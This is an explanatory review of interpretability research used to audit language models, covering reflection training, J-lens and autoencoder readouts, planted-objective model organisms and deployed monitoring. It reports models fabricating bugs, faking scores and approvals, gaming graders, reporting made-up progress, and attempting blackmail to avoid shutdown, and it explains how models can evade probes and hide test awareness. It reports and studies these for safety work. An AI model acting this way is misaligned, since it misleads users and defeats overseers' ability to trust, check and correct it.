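Preventive steering keeps a trait out. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues tried to put something in, based on their theory of the J-space. If a model reasons with concepts that it could put into words, then changing what it would say about a situation should change how it acts there, even if nobody asks. Their method makes each training example in four steps:

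1. They took 10,000 tasks from the environments Anthropic uses for reinforcement learning, had Claude Haiku 4.5 work on them, and cut each transcript off at a random turn. In some transcripts the model had already done something wrong, in others it might be about to, and others were random.
2. They added a user message that asks for reflection, for example about the most honest thing to do now.
3. They gave the same model 20 principles from Anthropic's constitution, a document about how its models should behave, and had it write two to four paragraphs applying the relevant ones to the task.
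4. They removed the principles, leaving the transcript, the question and the reflection.

In one transcript, the model silenced a failing test by replacing a form's save function with a single line that returns false. The reflection identifies this as deceptive.

They then fine-tuned Haiku 4.5 on these examples, with a loss that covers only the set $R$ of positions in the reflection:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t \in R} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

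Computing the loss on the whole transcript would also have trained the model to repeat the bad behaviour in some transcripts. If the researchers had corrected that behaviour first, the model could have learned from the corrections, so the experiment would no longer have tested the theory.

The restricted loss can still change how the model processes the transcript. The reflection's tokens attend to earlier positions, so the gradient of the loss passes back through attention to the activations there. Training can make those activations more useful for writing the reflection. The causal mask prevents them from depending on a later question, so any such change is also present when no question follows.

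Two benchmarks tested behaviour without any request to reflect. In the first, the model read one of 27 long transcripts in which an agent failed to find a software bug and invented one by editing the code. The model then wrote a short progress report, which a language model graded from 0 for an explicit admission to 1 for presenting the bug as real. The average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, mostly because the model now openly admitted the truth where it had previously only let a careful reader work it out.

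The second benchmark has 100 role-plays in which the system prompt gives the model a job with a hidden deceptive aim, such as exaggerating a client's legal risk to earn higher fees. Refusing and telling the user scores 0, promoting the aim scores 1, and doing neither scores 0.5. The average score fell from 0.38 to 0.05.

After training, words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" appeared more often in the J-lens readouts while the model was still reading the test prompts. To check whether these representations caused the improvement, Gurnee and colleagues ablated the J-lens vectors of the ethics and reflection words that had increased most, 176 for the first benchmark and 63 for the second.

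| Benchmark | J-lens vectors | Before training | After training | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented bugs | Intact | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| Invented bugs | Ablated | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| Hidden aims | Intact | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.33 |
| Hidden aims | Ablated | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.25 |

On the first benchmark, the ablation left the untrained model's score unchanged and removed most of the trained model's improvement. The second result is weaker evidence because the ablation also made the untrained model more deceptive, so part of its effect is unrelated to what the training added. With the vectors ablated in both models, the trained one was still better by 0.25, about three quarters of the original difference. Most of the improvement on this benchmark must therefore depend on other words, or on changes that the J-lens doesn't detect.

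Even the first result may have a simpler explanation. The ablation may make it harder for the model to write words like "honest", which it would need for an open admission. The untrained model's unchanged score doesn't rule this out, because that model made fewer such admissions to begin with. Ablating the same number of J-lens vectors for unrelated words would show only whether general damage caused the result.

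In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda calls the technique very cool but thinks it provides little evidence about the J-lens theory, because several other theories of how language models work could have suggested it. Training on thousands of texts in favour of honesty might make a model more honest through many mechanisms. The method can be useful for changing behaviour whether or not the theory is right. However, both benchmarks consist of situations that call for candour or refusal, so they don't test whether the trained model also becomes suspicious of harmless instructions or confesses to things it hasn't done.

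### Training against a readout

Reflection training uses the J-lens only afterwards, to examine the result. A more direct approach would add a term to the loss that penalises the model whenever a probe or lens detects deception. The danger is that the model can lower this penalty by representing deception in a form that the probe or lens misses, instead of by ceasing to deceive.

Suppose a model represents deception as the vector (1, 1) and a probe reads the first number. Training to lower that reading could remove the representation by shrinking the vector to (0, 0). It could also change the vector to (0, 1), and later layers could adapt to read the second number. The probe reads 0 in both cases. If deception helps the model earn reward elsewhere in training, the second solution has the lower total loss. Real models represent information in thousands of dimensions, so a given probe ignores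 many directions.

Adding more probes doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Neural Chameleons* (2025) reports that a model trained to evade some activation probes also evaded others that weren't used in training. A low probe reading is therefore much weaker evidence after such training than before it. OpenAI is reluctant to grade its models' chains of thought because it has the same concern about written reasoning.

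The methods in this section carry this risk to different degrees. Preventive steering adds a fixed vector and leaves the loss unchanged, so it doesn't reward a low reading. But the weights adapt to that vector, so a test of the finished model should measure its behaviour as well as its activations along that direction. Reflection training doesn't directly optimise the J-lens readout, but it does train the model to produce the kind of words that the lens then finds. "Honest" in a readout may reflect a better intention or a stronger habit of talking about honesty, and only the model's behaviour can distinguish the two.

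Selecting models by a readout can have a similar effect to training on it, even without a gradient. If developers train many versions of a model and keep the one with the cleanest readout, they favour versions whose problems the readout misses as well as versions that are really better. Keeping some readouts out of both training and selection preserves a more independent check until developers start choosing models by those too.

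## What internal readouts have shown in audits of production models

Before releasing a model, developers look for unwanted behaviour and try to find its causes. When Anthropic's researchers audited Claude Opus 4.6, they read descriptions from natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which turn activations into text. They have also applied the J-lens to transcripts from that audit.

### Replies in the wrong language

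Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined a conversation in which the model switched to Russian. The NLA's descriptions referred to Russian before the user mentioned vodka, which was the first plausible hint of Russian in the conversation. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still answered in Russian.

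They then counted the languages named in the descriptions for five conversations, in each of which the model switched to a different language. The language it switched to came up well before the model used it, while other foreign languages hardly came up. An NLA that just tended to mention foreign languages would not produce this pattern.

The model seemed to be guessing the user's native language from very weak cues. The researchers suspected that the cause was faulty fine-tuning examples, in which the prompt had been translated into English but the response was still in the original language. A model can only predict such responses by working out which language the prompt was translated from. The researchers later found examples like this in the training data.

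The faulty examples are evidence that doesn't depend on the NLA. They make the explanation likely, though the direct test would be to train the model without them and see whether the switching stops.

### A tool that returned the wrong number

In another test from the same audit, the user told Opus 4.6 to compute a sum with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the auditors had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy.

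This could be deliberate concealment, but the NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on its own result. The descriptions referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer. An attribution graph provided further evidence that the model had done the calculation itself. Features for "ends in 91" were active while the model read the problem, and they outweighed an "ends in 92" feature from the tool's output. The graph doesn't show whether the model meant to hide the conflict.

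J-lens readouts of a similar case included the word "hiding" before the wrong number had come back. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* attributes this to the system prompt, which described tool calls as private. A suspicious word in a readout can therefore come from the instructions rather than a plan.

Claims about motives are harder to check. In a training transcript from Claude Mythos Preview, the model used a macro in a task where macros were not allowed, and set a variable called "No_macro_used" to true. The NLA described this as a trick to mislead a grader. The false variable is visible in the code, but the model's written output never mentions a grader.

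### A fabricated bug

One J-lens case comes from a session in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The task was to find a bug in a kernel, the core of an operating system. Opus 4.6 found none, so it decided to insert one and present it as a discovery.

"Panic" appeared in the readout at the comma where the model switched from searching to fabricating. "Fake" appeared at the verb "add", before the model had written any word related to deception. It stayed in the readout while the model alternated between inserting the bug and searching again for a real one.

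"Fake" accurately describes what the model was about to add, and the lens detected it slightly earlier than a reader of the text could have. "Panic" is more doubtful because it is also the technical term for a kernel crash, so it may have nothing to do with the model's own state. The model then discussed the plan in its text, so a monitor reading the transcript could also have caught the plan.

In similar cases from the audit, "manipulation" appeared in the lens's output while the model wrote false values into a score file instead of improving the system being scored. "Fake" and "fraud" appeared when it had a subagent approve its action and then passed this off as a person's approval. These are selected examples. To judge how well the lens would work as an alarm, we would also need to know how often such words appear in honest sessions.

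A readout can also suggest a more innocent explanation for behavior that looks deceptive. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.5, the model searched for interpretability research, and the auditor returned invented results saying that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The model ignored them and reported made-up progress instead. The readout at the search results included "fake", "injection" and "fraud". The model had apparently ignored the results because it took them for a prompt injection (outside text meant to manipulate it) rather than to cover up bad news, though this doesn't excuse the made-up progress.

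### Removing the recognition of a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would, and it doesn't always say that it has recognised one. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that Opus 4.6 identified tests more often than Opus 4.5 when asked afterwards (45.5% compared with 12.5%), but brought up the possibility less often without being asked (2.3% compared with 11.0%). *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites these figures to show that models can mention tests less often without recognising fewer of them.

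Gurnee and colleagues tested whether this recognition affects behaviour. In their scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 has access to a company's email and learns that an executive plans to shut the model down that day and is having an affair. While the model read the emails, the J-lens showed "leverage" and the start of "blackmail", and later "threat" and "survival". It also showed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt.

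The researchers chose 28 tokens related to artificial situations, such as "fake", "scenario", "simulation" and "testing". They removed the corresponding J-lens directions at every position in the middle layers and ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each.

| In 180 runs | Intact model | Directions removed |
|---|---|---|
| The model says that the scenario is a test | 71% | 3% |
| The model attempts blackmail | 0 | 13 (7%) |

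The fall from 71% to 3% may be partly because removing the direction for "testing" makes it harder for the model to write about tests. But the model's reasoning also changed. It treated the shutdown as real, and in a few runs it concluded that blackmail was its only option. The difference between thirteen blackmail attempts and none is unlikely to be chance, although all the runs come from variations of one story.

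The result is good evidence that these directions contribute to the model's restraint in this scenario, and that the unaltered model's score makes it look safer than it would be if it took the situation as real. But in 167 of the 180 altered runs, the model still did not attempt blackmail, usually because it considered blackmail wrong regardless of its own situation, so the result doesn't show that the restraint was mainly an act for the evaluators.

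Removing 28 directions at every position could weaken the model's judgement in other ways, so 7% is not an estimate of how often Sonnet 4.5 would blackmail someone in real use.

### Signs of awareness that the model doesn't mention

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that Opus 4.6 knew it was being tested but didn't say so. They picked 50 random tokens from each of the model's transcripts, used the NLA to describe the activations there, and counted the transcript as aware if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. More than 5% of transcripts counted as aware on 10 of 16 evaluations. On 7 of those 10, the model never mentioned being tested.

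Two of 50 ordinary Claude Code sessions counted as aware of being tested, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. This rule inevitably produces some false alarms. If one description in a thousand wrongly mentioned a test, about 5% of transcripts would count as aware.

The researchers couldn't check the results against the model's actual beliefs, so they tested whether the measure moved in the expected direction. Rewriting prompts to look more like real requests lowered the measure or left it unchanged on all eleven evaluations, though several differences were within noise. Adding a steering vector for evaluation awareness raised the measure, and subtracting the vector lowered it.

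However, the NLA might label a text as a benchmark because it picks up on traces of an exam format, even if the original model didn't. Realistic prompts also remove those traces. The steering experiment avoids this problem by keeping the prompts the same, but it mainly shows that the NLA can detect a vector the researchers added. They recommend using the measure only for comparisons, since a score of 20% doesn't mean the model believes it is being tested 20% of the time. On the blackmail scenario, the NLA detected less awareness than the model expressed in its own reasoning.

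### The assistant's reactions while it reads

Many of these readouts contain reactions to a text rather than words from it. Post-training seems to make such reactions appear earlier. Gurnee and colleagues compared a post-trained model with its base model on a message from a user whose pain was gone after taking Tylenol. The dose was either 1,000 mg, which is normal, or 8,000 mg, a dangerous overdose. They read the activation at the word "is" in "all my pain is gone", before the user had asked for anything.

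| Dose | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 mg | "pain", "now", "feels" | "safely", "safe", "maximum" |
| 8,000 mg | "pain", "now", "feels" | "unsafe", "dangerous", "WARNING" |

Nine prompts that mentioned a bereavement in passing gave a similar result. Both models expressed sympathy in their replies, but words such as "sorry" and "grief" ranked higher in the post-trained model's readouts at token positions in the user's message. A base model has to predict the user's next word at these positions. Post-training may free them for preparing the reply, since the model then writes only the assistant's replies.

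The post-trained model's readouts also contained comments on its own behaviour. When the researchers started its answer with the option it liked less, "BUT" appeared strongly in the readout, much more than in the base model's. The model still argued for that option in 88% of cases. When they started its answer with a factual error or an obviously wrong claim about someone else's preference, it almost always corrected itself or stopped.

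In another experiment, the researchers told the post-trained model and the base model not to think about something, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while copying a sentence. The forbidden concept appeared in both models' readouts. Words beginning with "fail" appeared in 93% of the post-trained model's trials and "damn" in 82%, compared with 17% and 30% for the base model. Neither appeared when the models were told to think about the concept. The words may mean that the model detected that it had failed to suppress the concept, but the instruction alone could also have triggered them. Gurnee and colleagues call their interpretation speculative.

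### Models with a planted objective

Nobody knows in advance what an audit of a production model should find, so researchers also test their methods on models they have trained to misbehave. Marks and colleagues built one that exploits supposed biases in reward models, the systems that score answers during training, and hides this. For example, it adds chocolate to recipes because it has learned that reward models prefer this.

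Gurnee and colleagues applied the J-lens at the start of this model's answers. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 tokens even on unrelated questions, such as what 17 times 23 is. Neither word appeared in a comparison model without the objective, or in the trained model when the researchers used the logit lens instead. But the researchers already knew which words to look for. An auditor without that knowledge would have had to notice them among ordinary words such as "assistant" and "chat".

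Another model studied had learned to cheat on coding tasks through reinforcement learning. Internal readouts at the start of its answers to ordinary coding requests included words such as "fake" and "secretly". These words were already common before the reinforcement learning, after the model had trained on documents about cheating, so they may partly reflect what it had read and not only what it was inclined to do.

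In a harder test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigate a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with the objective from Marks and colleagues, without telling the agent what the objective was. The agent succeeded if it discovered that the model knew it was exploiting biases in reward models. It could succeed using only an NLA and conversation with the model, without searching the model's training data. The NLA's own training didn't include the documents that planted the objective, though the NLA started as a copy of the model, which had been trained on them. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help.

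The NLA still improved the agent's success rate when the agent had access to all the training data. But when the agent could search only the pretraining data, it usually found the relevant documents almost at once, and the NLA added nothing. The NLA mainly helped the agent connect odd behaviours to a common cause. It didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviours the agent discovered.

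Two choices may have made the task easier. The researchers trained the NLA just before the middle of the model, where an earlier study had found a feature for reward-model bias. An NLA two thirds of the way through, the depth they normally use, named individual biases but not the idea behind them. In a real audit, nobody would know which layer to choose. The researchers also extended the scoring rules from an earlier study to give credit for evidence from inside the model, which seems reasonable but favours tools that provide it.

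### A model that marks the tests it recognises

Donnelly and colleagues built a model to test whether readouts can detect unspoken evaluation awareness. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 documents describing a fictional family of models that write the symbol § in their answers whenever they believe they are being tested. Further training stopped the model from discussing tests or the symbol in its reasoning. The presence or absence of the symbol then labels each answer as evaluation-aware or not.

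How often the model writes the symbol depends on what it is told about being evaluated. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, it wrote the symbol in 5% of answers, and in 94% when the system prompt said it was being evaluated. When the prompt said it wasn't, the rate was below 1% on every dataset tested.

The researchers then tried to predict the symbol from activations recorded before it appeared. They fitted the methods on the original Qwen model so that none could learn what the symbol meant. The table gives the AUC (0.5 is chance) just before the model starts reasoning. WildChat contains real conversations with users, BBH contains reasoning problems, and the other two datasets test evaluation awareness.

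| Dataset | J-lens, Anthropic's word list | J-lens, extended word list | Best probe | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| BBH | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| Triggers | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Median | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.63 |

With Anthropic's word list, the J-lens was barely better than guessing. A version that used more words about evaluation and subtracted the score for words about deployment did better, but it was the best of 22, so its lead may be partly luck. The BBH results are also weaker evidence than they look, because the first word of the prompt alone predicted the symbol with an AUC of 0.97.

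The label mostly follows signs of an exam, such as multiple-choice questions, rather than the suspicion that a harmful request is a safety test. A method that detected only that suspicion would therefore score badly here. The model might recognise a test only after it starts reasoning, in which case an earlier reading would miss it. Training the model not to discuss tests may also have changed how it represents them.

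These results are compatible with the blackmail experiment, because removing a set of directions can change behaviour in one scenario even if the strength of those directions doesn't reliably distinguish the prompts that a model recognises as tests. But an auditor who finds no words about testing in a J-lens readout has little reason to conclude that the model is unaware of being tested. The J++ lens might do better, but Donnelly and colleagues didn't test it.

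### Monitoring in current practice

Developers want such methods partly because the usual way of monitoring agents is becoming less dependable. They typically have one AI model review another's actions and written reasoning, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). AISI has used its pre-release tests of models to track the properties that make this review possible. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

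Anthropic's interpretability team has changed its priorities in response. Its main aim used to be a complete account of how neural networks work. It now concentrates on research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside basic research on how models think and generalise (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

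One reason Lindsey gives is that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve many more problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning. Another is the need to investigate incidents in which Claude and other AI systems have carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems, or tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Finding the cause often requires knowing what the model was representing when it acted, which its text may not reveal.

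For continuous monitoring, developers use simpler tools. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system for the company's internal use that starts with activation probes, followed by a reviewer model, an investigative agent and a further automated investigation. People respond to the findings. According to *Rogue AI agents*, the probes check every token the model generates and pass on anything worrying. Unlike NLAs, probes take little enough compute to run on every token.

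Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also developed probes that pass suspicious cases to a language model, but these are meant to catch misuse by people. *AI safety at the frontier* (2026) reports that Anthropic's version, which screens for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, held up well against deliberate attacks. Google DeepMind's version screens for cyberattacks, and known jailbreaks got past every method tested more than 1% of the time. Neither system addresses the possibility that a model learns to evade its probes during reinforcement learning. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) cautions that many monitoring techniques are new and researchers don't yet understand well how effective they are.
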